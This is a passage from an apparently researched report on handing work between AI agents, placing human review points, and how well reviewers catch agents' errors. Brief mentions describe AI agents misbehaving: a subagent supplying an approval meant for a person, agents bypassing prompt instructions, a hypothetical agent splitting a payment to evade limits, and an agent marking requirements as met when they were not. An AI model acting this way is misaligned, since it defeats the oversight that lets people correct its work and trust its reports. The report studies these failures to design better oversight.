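| Claude, PythonIO | 53.5% | 61.4% | 96.1% | 97.6% |
| GPT-4o, LogiQA | 67.5% | 71.5% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Claude, LogiQA | 79.5% | 79.6% | 78.0% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4o, AGIEval | 43.7% | 57.4% | 59.5% | 77.2% |
| Claude, AGIEval | 58.2% | 89.0% | 86.6% | 89.7% |

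Claude answered 53.54% of the PythonIO questions correctly when working alone. As planner, it was wrong in only 3.94% of cases, so nearly all of the 36-point gain was present before the first handoff. GPT-4o's PythonIO pipeline ended with the same accuracy as its planners had on average, so its later stages produced no net improvement.

Something else must have raised the planners' accuracy, possibly different instructions or a different answer format, but the study does not isolate the effect of either. The format could matter if, for example, the simple version marked correct answers as wrong because it could not parse them.

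The simple PythonIO pipelines support the same conclusion, because their accuracy varies with the last model. Those ending with Gemini scored 99%, those ending with GPT-4o 72% to 73%, and those ending with Claude 61% to 64%. In the Gemini, Gemini, GPT-4o pipeline, GPT-4o apparently replaced many correct answers with wrong ones. The accountable version scored 98%. Since GPT-4o planners scored 89% on their own, perhaps nine points of the gain came from making better use of Gemini's answers. That would be a real benefit of the handoff, but much smaller than the 27 points in the comparison.

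The all-GPT-4o pipeline on AGIEval provides better evidence of repair. Its accuracy rose from about 60% at the planner to 77% at the end. If the repair rates refer to AGIEval, most of this gain came from the critic, because GPT-4o executors repaired only 12 answers there. The executor and critic were the same model, so the critic's instructions, its access to both earlier answers, or the structured format may have helped. The experiment changed all three together, so it can't separate their effects.

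Barrak also concludes that unstructured pipelines reduce performance, but only Gemini sometimes did worse in the simple pipeline than alone. GPT-4o and Claude did better in the pipeline on all three question sets, sometimes slightly and sometimes by a lot.

The accountable pipelines cost about two to three times as much as a single model and took roughly 8 to 10 times as long as the fastest setups. Making three model calls per question would account for much of the extra cost even without structured handoffs. All three models are old, and newer ones may make different mistakes. A better test would use the same instructions and answer format in both pipelines and change only what one agent passes to the next. Barrak's study is a stronger argument for recording each stage than for structured handoffs, because without those records nobody could have seen that most of the PythonIO gain came before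 any handoff.

### Switching between cheaper and stronger models

Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the handoff in *The Handoff Tax*. They kept the software setup the same and changed only which model took over, when, and what it received. A cheaper model started a coding task and a stronger one finished it, or the reverse. The pairs were Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol.

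Ganz and colleagues tested four ways of handing work from one model to another, using all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and seven switch points. The receiving model always got the edited files. It also got the full history, a summary by the outgoing model, a summary it wrote itself from the history, or nothing more. Including runs by single models, there were 58,000 runs. They set the latest switch point at the median length of the starting model's complete runs on tasks of similar difficulty, so roughly half of the runs ended before reaching it. Because a run that ended before its switch point involved no handoff, they compared formats only on tasks where a switch had occurred under all four.

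The table gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task. The results for each model alone differ between columns because different tasks reached the switch.

| What the receiver gets | Haiku to Opus | Opus to Haiku | Luna to Sol | Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No switch, cheaper model | 60.7%, $0.40 | 54.6%, $0.41 | 58.7%, $0.06 | 63.6%, $0.05 |
| No switch, stronger model | 79.2%, $0.72 | 75.8%, $0.85 | 83.7%, $0.47 | 85.8%, $0.47 |
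| Full history | 69.2%, $1.61 | 65.6%, $0.51 | 67.5%, $0.36 | 81.0%, $0.41 |
| Summary by outgoing model | 71.8%, $0.75 | 66.8%, $0.52 | 68.8%, $0.27 | 79.8%, $0.43 |
| Summary by incoming model | 69.6%, $0.98 | 63.7%, $0.53 | 68.8%, $0.43 | 80.4%, $0.42 |
| Files only | 72.4%, $0.81 | 60.9%, $0.59 | 79.7%, $0.50 | 75.4%, $0.43 |

Ganz and colleagues measure quality with the fraction of the gap between the two models that a handoff recovers:

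quality recovery = 100 × (R − R_cheap) / (R_strong − R_cheap)

R is the success rate after the handoff, and the other two terms are each model's success rate alone. A stronger model that took over with the full history recovered 47% of the gap for Claude and 36% for GPT, averaged over the switch points. With only the files, it recovered 64% and 84%, respectively.

When work passed to the cheaper model instead, removing the history made the results worse. That model recovered 50% of the gap for Claude and 79% for GPT with the full history, but only 28% and 53% without it. The differences in success rate between full history and files only were statistically significant in all four cases. After a switch to Opus, each step cost 2.2 times as much with the full history as with Haiku's summary. After a switch to Haiku, the agent took 1.6 times as many steps without the history.

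For the Claude pair, switching from Haiku to Opus with the full history was worse than discarding Haiku's work and starting again with Opus. Based on combined results from the separate runs, starting again would have cost $0.90, including the cost of Haiku's work, and solved 79.2% of tasks. Telling Opus that another model had done the earlier work raised its success rate by only about one point.

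These results help explain why KC and Budathoki found the full history useful. In their main experiment, all the handoffs came from Qwen, and none of the successors was a much stronger model. A history seems to help a successor that could not easily have done the work itself, but hinder one that could have done it better than the previous model. Ganz and colleagues suggest that the stronger model may become anchored to the weaker one's mistakes, but they did not test this directly.

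The full history includes both the evidence the sender found and the conclusions it drew, and the files-only format removes both. The experiment therefore can't show how the payment agent would perform if it received the fare page without the intake agent's note. The record for step 7 is based on the assumption that the page would help.

The direction of the switch had a different effect on other tasks. In conversations where users revealed their requirements gradually, switching from Haiku to Opus recovered 86% of the gap, while switching from Opus to Haiku recovered 31%. On difficult web searches, switching from Luna to Sol recovered 95.8% of the gap but cost more than starting again with Sol. Ganz and colleagues tested only the full history on these tasks, so their comparison of formats covers only coding.

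SWE-bench Verified, which both studies used, has serious flaws. OpenAI audited 138 of its tasks that models often failed and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct repairs. It also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training. Epoch AI, a research organisation, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. Faulty tests lower scores for every format, so they probably affect absolute rates more than comparisons on the same tasks. Training exposure is a greater concern because a stronger model that remembers a repair could do better when no inherited history leads it elsewhere. Ganz and colleagues also ran each task only once per configuration.

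### Structured handovers in hospitals

Doctors have used structured handoffs for longer, and researchers have measured the effects on patients. The best-known format is I-PASS, which stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver. In the last part, the receiving doctor repeats the main points back. Amy Starmer and colleagues introduced it in nine children's hospitals and reported the results in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014). Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Harm from preventable errors fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100 admissions. Handoffs took about as long as before.

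The study compared each hospital before and after the change and had no control hospitals. The rate of harm that doctors could not have prevented hardly changed, which makes a general improvement in care a less likely explanation. But the programme also included workshops, role-play and observation by senior doctors, so the format alone may not explain the results. Three of the nine hospitals saw no significant fall in errors even though their handovers improved. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) analysed 705 handovers and found that eight of nine targeted elements had improved after 18 months, but found no significant change in outcomes such as readmissions and urinary tract infections.

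Hospitals also struggle to keep staff using the format, which *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* identifies as its most evident limitation. That problem should be smaller for agents, because software can refuse a record with an empty field. Reading back is harder to transfer to agents. A doctor who repeats the main points may notice that something does not fit and can ask a colleague about it, whereas the payment agent could repeat "refundable, $640" accurately without looking for the fare page.

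*Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* describes a handover as a transfer of "patient information and accountability between two health professionals". The airline has to name somebody to answer for what happens after the payment agent takes over, because the agent cannot be accountable in the way a doctor who takes over a patient can.

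## Where to place review points and what to show at them

A review point is a planned place in a run where work stops, or where somebody samples it, so that a person or a checking system can approve, correct or reject it. The refund had two review points. At step 8, the employee could still have stopped the payment but saw only a summary. At step 11, the checking agent examined the record after the payment had gone through.

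### Five types of review

| Type | Trigger | What pauses | What the reviewer can do | How the run resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | The agent finishes a plan | Every action that changes something | Accept the plan, edit it or take over the task | The agent follows the accepted version |
| Action approval | The agent requests an action on a preset list, such as a payment | That action and any that depend on it | Approve, reject or sometimes edit it | The software carries out the approved action or tells the agent about the refusal |
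| Milestone review | A stage of the work ends | The next stage | Accept the result, correct it or send it back | The next stage starts from the accepted result |
| Escalation | The agent is unsure, or software detects something unusual | The step in question | Answer a question, choose an option or take over | The agent continues with the answer in its history |
| Sampling afterwards | A schedule or a random draw | Nothing | Correct the outcome if possible, or change the agent | Later runs use the changes |

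Plan approval is most useful for catching misunderstandings. Anthropic (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to delete last month's emails and emails from a particular person. The agent deletes every email in either group, when the user may have meant only emails in both. If the agent had first shown a plan stating what it would delete, the user could have caught any misunderstanding. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a mode in which it reads files and asks questions but changes nothing until the user has seen its plan.

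In the refund case, the plan would have been something like "find out whether the fare is refundable, and pay if it is". A reviewer would have been right to approve it. The intake agent made its mistake while carrying the plan out.

Requiring approval for individual actions places the review closer to the point where harm could occur. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy. CodeBuddy can read files freely but by default must ask for approval before it edits a file, runs a command or contacts a website. IMDA considers it sufficient to let the reviewer approve or reject simple requests. For high-risk requests, it suggests that companies could also require the reviewer to write down a reason.

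Milestone reviews stop an error in one stage from spreading to the next. At Bank of Singapore, agents draft memos on where customers' wealth came from. People review the work after the agents assess the financial documents and again before the bank relies on the memo. In the refund case, the equivalent would be to review the intake agent's note before step 7.

Escalation depends on the agent detecting that it needs help. Anthropic reports that Claude asks for clarification on 16.4% of turns in the most complex tasks, more than twice the rate in the simplest ones. This suggests that Claude can to some extent detect its own uncertainty, but Anthropic cautions that it may not always stop at the right moments. The intake agent detected no uncertainty, so it would not have stopped. IMDA also recommends triggers that do not depend on the agent's judgement, such as a delivery route twice as long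 as the median.

Sampling catches few individual errors but can reveal a pattern. Suppose the airline pays 1,000 refunds, 4% of them wrongly, and an employee checks 50 at random, catching half the errors she sees. She has a 2.5% chance of catching any particular wrong refund but about a 64% chance of catching at least one, and one might be enough to show that the intake agent misreads fare pages.

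### Tying an approval to one action

An approval covers only what the reviewer saw. If the employee approves $640 to the customer's original card and the payment agent then changes the amount or the card, nobody has approved the new payment. To prevent this, the software can store the exact details at approval and compare them with the payment just before it goes out. If anything differs, the software should send the request back to the employee.

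The facts behind an approval can change too. While the request waits, another department might refund the same customer. The payment would still match the approved details, but the airline would no longer owe the money. The software should recheck those facts before it pays, and approvals should expire.

CodeBuddy shows why the scope of an approval matters. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a command can be permanent for a project or for that command. In IMDA's example, a developer has permanently allowed a command that downloads documentation. If a later command begins the same way but also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can require fresh approval, but only if its monitoring software recognises the command as suspicious. IMDA gives no figures for how often it does.

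Comparing the full text of the two commands would be more reliable, but even identical commands can do different things, for example if somebody has edited a script that the command runs. Anthropic warns of a similar problem with tools that run on another company's computers, because the operator can change a tool after the user has approved it. An approval should name the version of the script or tool wherever possible.

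A plan shown for approval has to be specific. The user-experience researcher Yocco, in *Designing For Agentic AI*, describes a travel agent program that proposes a specific 2:30 PM replacement when a flight is cancelled. The user can accept the plan, edit it or handle the problem herself. If the last seat sells before the agent can book it, the agent needs a new approval. If the plan were only "find another flight", the user would be approving almost any flight at almost any price.

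The software must also verify that the approval came from a person, and not from a subagent as in the Claude Opus 4.6 audit. IMDA advises companies to enforce approvals through the system itself where they can, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. In the refund example, the payment service could reject any payment that lacks an approval stored where the agents have no write access.

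### When a review is worth its cost

The following rule is an illustration, not an established standard. Place a review where

chance of error × loss avoided × chance the reviewer catches it > cost of the review.

Suppose 4% of refunds are wrong, each wrong refund costs the airline $640, and each review costs $5 in staff time. A reviewer who catches half the errors saves an average of 0.04 × $640 × 0.5, or $12.80, per refund reviewed. One who catches a tenth saves $2.56, which is less than the review costs. A reviewer must catch about 20% of the errors to break even. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny, could easily push the catch rate below that.

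The next table changes one or two of the figures at a time. All of them are invented.

| Review | Loss avoided | Catch rate | Average saving | Worth $5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before payment, careful reviewer | $640 | 50% | $12.80 | Yes |
| Before payment, hasty reviewer | $640 | 10% | $2.56 | No |
| After payment, careful reviewer, a quarter of the money recoverable | $160 | 50% | $3.20 | No |
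| One $20 voucher | $20 | 50% | $0.40 | No |
| 100 vouchers that depend on the same reading of a rule | $2,000 | 50% | $40.00 | Yes |

The third row shows why the check at step 11 comes too late. Once the money has gone, a reviewer who finds the error can save only what the airline can recover. The actual check saves nothing, because the checking agent looks only at the record's format and cannot notice a wrong fare. To prevent the loss, the airline would have to give the agent the fare page and move the check ahead of step 9.

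Alternatively, the airline could make the payment reversible for longer. Yocco recommends telling users how long they have to undo an action, for example 15 minutes. If the airline held each refund for a day before releasing it, a proper check at step 11 would still be in time. Reversibility also reduces the need for advance approval, because approval would then save only the cost of correcting a mistake.

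A review is often best placed just before an irreversible action, because the reviewer then has all the evidence the run has produced. An earlier review makes sense if the later steps are expensive or if the error would be harder to recognise by then. In the refund case, the error would be harder to recognise later because the fare page disappears from view at step 7.

The voucher rows show the danger of judging small actions one at a time. No single voucher justifies a review, but if the intake agent has saved a misread rule in its memory, all 100 vouchers may be wrong. The last row uses a 4% chance of this. The airline could trigger a review when the day's total reaches a limit, which would also catch an agent that split one large payment into several small ones. The Foundation for American Innovation proposes a similar "risk budget" that caps an agent's cumulative exposure over a long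 run.

Delay adds to the cost of a review. If each hour of waiting costs the airline $1 in phone calls and lost goodwill, and requests wait ten hours, a review costs $15 and even the careful reviewer is no longer worth having. When nobody is available to review an action, IMDA recommends denying it by default. That is sensible for a refund, which can wait, but could be harmful for a request to block a fraudulent transfer. The airline should therefore set a default for each type of action.

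The rule also leaves out the cost of wrongly rejecting valid refunds. If a reviewer rejects 2% of valid refunds and each mistake costs $100 to fix, the average saving of $12.80 falls by about $1.92.

Companies usually have to work with rougher scores. Dayos, which automates office software, rated each type of IT request by how serious a mistake would be, whether it could be reversed, and whether a person could realistically review the work. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection of these biweekly. For another 30%, such as repairing failed connections between systems, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

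None of Dayos's three scores measures how often the agent gets a type of request wrong. The audits could provide that error rate for the automated requests, and the engineers' rejections a rough estimate for the rest.

### What the reviewer needs to see

At step 8, the airline could have shown the employee this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Pay $640 to the card used for the booking |
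| Question for the reviewer | Is this customer entitled to a refund? |
| Agent's claim | The fare is refundable |
| Original evidence | The fare page from step 3, open at "This fare is non-refundable" |
| Alternatives | Refuse the refund, offer a voucher or ask the fares team |
| Doubts | Nobody has compared the claim with the page |
| What nobody can undo | The airline may not be able to recover the money |

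The claim, evidence and doubts can come directly from the handoff record. The employee can see from the question what she is approving, which the original request did not specify. Listing alternatives lets her compare paying with refusing, which is harder when the screen shows only a payment that looks reasonable.

IMDA recommends keeping requests short and avoiding long logs and raw data. That is good advice, but a company could follow it and still show only the agent's summary, as the airline did. A better way to save the employee's time is to show the relevant sentence from the page, with a link to the whole page.

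IMDA also suggests including a confidence score. Yocco expects such scores to make people look harder at uncertain proposals. In the refund case, a score could have made things worse, because the intake agent would probably have reported high confidence in its wrong note. Yocco's measure of success is a correlation above 0.8 between the agent's confidence and the rate at which users accept its proposals. But users who followed the score would produce a high correlation even if the score were inaccurate. A company should instead compare the score with how often the agent is right.

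Plain-language explanations have a similar weakness. In another example from CodeBuddy, the agent proposes a command to back up a database and explains that it will leave the original unchanged. The explanation is accurate and much easier to read than the command. But it doesn't mention that the backup file's name contains only the database's name and the date, so a second backup on the same day would normally overwrite the first. A reviewer who can also see the command might notice this.

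Yocco's *Identifying Necessary Transparency Moments In Agentic AI (Part 1)* recommends that designers and engineers decide which parts of a run to show by mapping every step and marking those where the agent makes a judgement rather than following a fixed rule. An insurance company that Yocco calls Meridian logged more than 50 events per claim. Its designers chose to show three: when the agent assessed the damage photos, read the police report and checked the customer's policy.

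The same exercise would have picked out step 3 of the refund, where the intake agent interpreted the fare page. Meridian's screen showed customers what the agent was doing, such as checking for exclusions. Yocco reports that this restored their confidence, but it did not make the assessments more accurate. In the refund case, a message reading "Checking fare rules" would have reassured the airline's employee while the agent was misreading those rules, when she needed to see the text of the fare page.

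### Official guidance and design practice

IMDA and Yocco agree that a person should approve serious and irreversible actions beforehand, but they differ on what counts as irreversible. IMDA includes sending communications, while Yocco's matrix of impact and reversibility treats sending a draft to a client as reversible, so the user hears about it only afterwards. IMDA's classification is safer because the client may have read the draft by then. The matrix also pairs low-impact irreversible actions with an undo button, which cannot work if they really are irreversible.

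The guidance on payments is less clear. Yocco calls a preview "non-negotiable" for a financial transaction of any amount, but elsewhere describes an agent that disputes charges under $50 on its own, with the user's advance permission. IMDA also lists payments as irreversible, but lets users set an amount above which they want to be asked. A threshold seems more practical than a preview of every payment, provided it also applies to the running total.

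Sources disagree most sharply on how to interpret a high approval rate. Yocco sets a target of more than 85% of plans accepted without edits and suggests reviewing the model if users take over more than 10% of the time. IMDA warns that reviewers who rarely reject or change anything may be approving without looking, and advises companies to track reviewers' response times as well. A high approval rate can come from a good agent or an inattentive reviewer. Yocco describes his targets as benchmarks to adjust for each field's risks. A company that used them to judge its reviewers would reward them for approving plans.

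In April 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance on responding to security incidents. Anthropic points out that each of the guidance's seven examples begins with an attacker. The refund involved no attacker, so it would not fit any of them. In January 2026, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) invited comments on securing agents. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the request's topics include human supervision and escalation. NIST (2026) intends to use the replies to inform voluntary guidelines.

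The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists a recurring view in the replies that human oversight should increase with an agent's autonomy. NIST's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin et al., 2026) reports wide agreement that existing security practices still apply to agents but need adapting. Neither point settles where a company should put a particular review. IMDA's examples are more useful for that, although they come from the companies themselves and don't report how many errors the reviews caught.

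### Frequent approval or supervision within limits

The case for frequent approval is that a person can stop a mistake before it does harm, and may have information the agent lacks. Anthropic acknowledges that whether an action is serious often depends on circumstances the model has no information about. Frequent approval also creates a record of who allowed what.

Anthropic nevertheless argues against making people approve every action. An agent may take hundreds of actions in a session, and users can get so used to the prompts that they click through them. Approving each action also takes up much of the time the agent saves, so the person might as well do the work herself. In the refund example, reviewing all 12 steps at $5 each would cost $60. Errors lose an average of only 4% of $640, or $25.60, so the reviews would cost more than they saved even if they caught every error.

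Anthropic proposes that people set the direction, review the results and step in when something goes wrong, while the agent works within firm limits and approval of individual actions remains a backstop. Anthropic sells agents and benefits if customers interrupt them less, but IMDA also considers continuous human oversight of every workflow impractical at scale. The Technology Policy Institute reports that respondents to NIST most often recommended minimal permissions, isolation from other systems, and controls that operate while the agent runs.

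Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, uses an agent this way to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the director of human resources chooses which records the agent may use and sets limits on expense claims and the total bank transfer. Special hardware blocks any action outside these bounds. The director makes one decision a month instead of approving every salary.

Such limits control how much an agent can lose, but an action can still be wrong within them. Terminal 3 sets its ceiling at base salaries plus a margin, so a mistake smaller than the margin would not trigger it. The refund would probably have passed too, because $640 is an ordinary amount and the money went to a real customer. Anthropic's email example is the same kind of failure, since the agent had permission to delete every message it deleted.

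Reviewing results can also miss errors. Customers who don't get a refund they are owed are likely to complain, but those who get one by mistake probably won't. If the airline waited for complaints, it would hear mostly about missing refunds.

For refunds, the airline could combine the two approaches. Software would block any payment unless the airline's own fare database listed the ticket as refundable, and would cap the total refunded each day. IMDA prefers fixed rules like these to instructions in a prompt. An employee would review blocked payments and any large ones, and somebody would check a sample of the rest. The employee would then see far fewer requests, and would have a specific reason to look closely at most of them.

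## How well reviewers catch agents' mistakes

A review point prevents a loss only if the reviewer notices the error. If the airline's agents get 4% of refunds wrong, an employee who reviews 50 a day will come across about two errors a day. If the agents get only 0.1% wrong, she will come across one about every 20 working days. She then has little practice at spotting errors and little reason to expect one. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". People have to step in when a machine fails, but they no longer do the routine work that would have prepared them to.

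*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises research showing that people monitor reliable systems less closely, which researchers call complacency, and are also prone to automation bias. In the paper's own interviews, 12 regular users of AI said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were short of time or when the system had done well before. Much of this is reasonable, since checking everything would often take more effort than it saved. But a reliable system's rare errors can look just like its correct work. A legal commentary published by Mondaq calls automation bias a predictable response to a reliable system and argues that reminders to "review carefully" will not fix it.

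### Explanations of single predictions

Showing reviewers the reasons for an output has had mixed results in experiments with single predictions. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept a model's advice whether or not it was correct. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) cites research in which explanations gave people a false sense of understanding, as well as studies in which they reduced over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) or under-reliance (rejecting correct advice).

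The effort of checking explains much of the difference. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a model's help. On hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the model also highlighted its route, because they could check the route faster than they could solve the maze. Explanations that were harder to check helped less, which suggests that an explanation helps when checking it takes less effort than redoing the task.

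An explanation must also contain something that could show the answer to be wrong. A loan officer can see at a glance that low income lowered an applicant's score by 15 points, but she can't tell from this whether the applicant will repay. In the refund case, the employee could read "This fare is non-refundable" in a few seconds and see that the agent's claim was false. She could have read a statement that the intake agent had consulted the fare page just as quickly, but it would only have reassured her.

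### Approving plans and actions

He, Demartini and Gadiraju tested whether people could correct an agent while it worked. They recruited 248 people online for six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. The agent, which ran on GPT-3.5, wrote a plan and carried it out. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, approve or change each action, do both or do neither. They measured whether the tasks ended correctly and whether people trusted the agent.

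Three of the six plans had flaws. Between 79% and 97% of people who could not edit the plans trusted the flawed ones, depending on the task and group. In one task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars, but the plan put both transactions in one step and the agent carried out only one of them. Nobody got the right result without editing the plan, and only 10% to 13% did with editing.

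Editing also lowered the average quality of all three plans that had been perfect, from 5.0 on a five-point scale to between 4.3 and 4.8. Reviewing individual actions helped most with a trip to Japan, where the plan was sound but the agent tended to choose an unsuitable itinerary. Success rose from 6% to 23% when people approved actions but could not edit the plan, so most of them still let the error through. Across all six tasks, 54% of runs succeeded with no human involvement and 56% when people could both edit the plan and review actions, which is not a significant difference.

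GPT-3.5 is far behind current models, so these success rates are weak evidence about newer agents. But the misplaced trust may well persist, because a stronger model can write a flawed plan that looks even more convincing.

### Checking finished work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and measured the errors they caught as well as their opinions.

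In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the right answer.

The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished run. Participants recognised wrong answers in 9 of 23 cases with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 12 of 23 with a short text that linked to evidence, and 15 of 23 with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted wrong answers often said the process looked reasonable. The tasks differed between the three summaries, so the ranking is tentative.

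For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface around requirements and assumptions, with links to the relevant steps and screenshots, and compared it with the original display.

| Measure | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time when people recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

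Participants found errors faster, but they made only two more correct judgements out of 48, which is not a meaningful improvement. The rise in misplaced confidence is more worrying. The interface's green ticks were quick to read, but they showed only that the agent had recorded a requirement as met, whether or not it had been. Participants could also do the tasks themselves in the browser, which may have hidden some of the difference between the displays.

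Developers may like a debugging tool that does little to help them find errors. Will Epperson and colleagues built AGDebugger, which lets developers rewind a team of agents, edit a message and run the rest again. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) reports that six people used it to look for errors in failed runs. They described the errors no better than with a simpler version, and spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before they edited anything. Eight others started with a list of the errors and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer. Two succeeded, yet the group rated the rewind feature 4.9 out of 5 on average. Most of the study's other results are also ratings, so it is better evidence that developers want such a tool than that they catch more errors with it.

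### Errors that pass the first check

The refund passed its final check, so the most relevant experiment is one in which the agent's errors also pass a check. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the automatic tests, and in two it passed the tests but broke a less obvious requirement. Participants were warned in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

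Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

A visible failure made people more careful only briefly, if at all. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a failed test, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and all 11 cases in the second group came from six people. The paper's other figures imply that people fixed one more defect than these counts show, probably in the first group. If the effect is real, the airline can't rely on one embarrassing refund to keep its employees alert for long.

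Time spent on a task was a better sign of a good review than the reviewer's confidence. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. When they succeeded, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Judging reviewers by clicks and keystrokes could therefore reward the wrong behaviour.

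The success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Between rounds, participants saw which of their solutions had failed. This feedback may have helped, but participants also had more practice by the second round, and there was no comparison group without feedback.

### Approvals and interruptions in everyday use

Anthropic's data on Claude Code show how often users approve or interrupt an agent, but not how many errors they catch. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users auto-approve all actions in about 20% of sessions. *Measuring agent autonomy*, jc-aiwiki's unofficial summary of the same data, gives a figure above 40% for users with 750 or more sessions. Interruptions also rise with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%.

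Experienced users may be moving from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. Users who approve actions one by one have less need to interrupt, because they can refuse a bad action before it happens. An interruption may also mean that the user changed their mind rather than that the agent made a mistake. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, reports that Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so part of the change may come from users adjusting the settings to their preferences.

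A user who watches an agent may still be unable to correct its mistakes. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a comparison of ways to oversee computer-use agents, in which the choice of method affected how many problematic actions users faced more than it affected their ability to correct them. This supports setting firm limits on what an agent can do, since limits still work when the user isn't paying attention.

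### Less interaction, more explanation

Jang and Sundar (2026), in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, argue that users of more autonomous agents need fewer routine exchanges but better explanations. They propose three types:

- **Action-process explanations** state what each agent did, in what order, why and with which tools.
- **Uncertainty explanations** state what the agents assumed and where the result is most likely to be wrong.
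- **Coordination explanations** state how the agents divided the work, whether they relied on the same sources and how they settled disagreements.

The argument for coordination explanations is that people may mistake agreement between agents for confirmation. In the refund case, the payment agent's record matched the intake agent's note only because the payment agent had received the claim from the intake agent. Jang and Sundar also want agents to explain their plans before they start, when users can still easily correct a misunderstanding.

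Jang and Sundar's paper makes an argument but doesn't test it with an experiment. More explanation can also lead people to skip it. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they sometimes skipped an agent's displayed reasoning because it took too much time or contained too much information. Jang and Sundar acknowledge this problem and say that ChatGPT's agent mode shows more steps than users can review. But a shorter summary can hide a mistake in one step of an otherwise sensible process, which may be why the flowchart in the Microsoft experiment failed.

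Jang and Sundar suggest letting users choose which explanations they see and when. That would reduce clutter, but an employee who suspects nothing has no reason to ask for more detail. The review screen should therefore show important assumptions by default, as the entry for doubts would have done at step 8. Participants in the Microsoft studies valued lists of assumptions, but the lists have not yet clearly improved people's accuracy.

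### When agents produce more than people can review

Even a good display can't help a reviewer who has no time to look at it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests merged per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it takes effect.

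The company came close to its goal after ten months. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
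| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. This suggests that reviewers spread about the same amount of detailed attention over far more work. It does not prove that they had stopped looking, since a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment.

He, Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, which they treat as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That is a fair reading, but the measure misses errors that nobody has noticed and those that developers repair in other ways. The study did not measure how many errors reviewers caught. The company had many new projects and no limits on its AI budget, so other companies may see less growth in output and less pressure on reviewers.

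Evidence from a wider sample is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with signs of it. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors may account for it.

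### Automated reviewers

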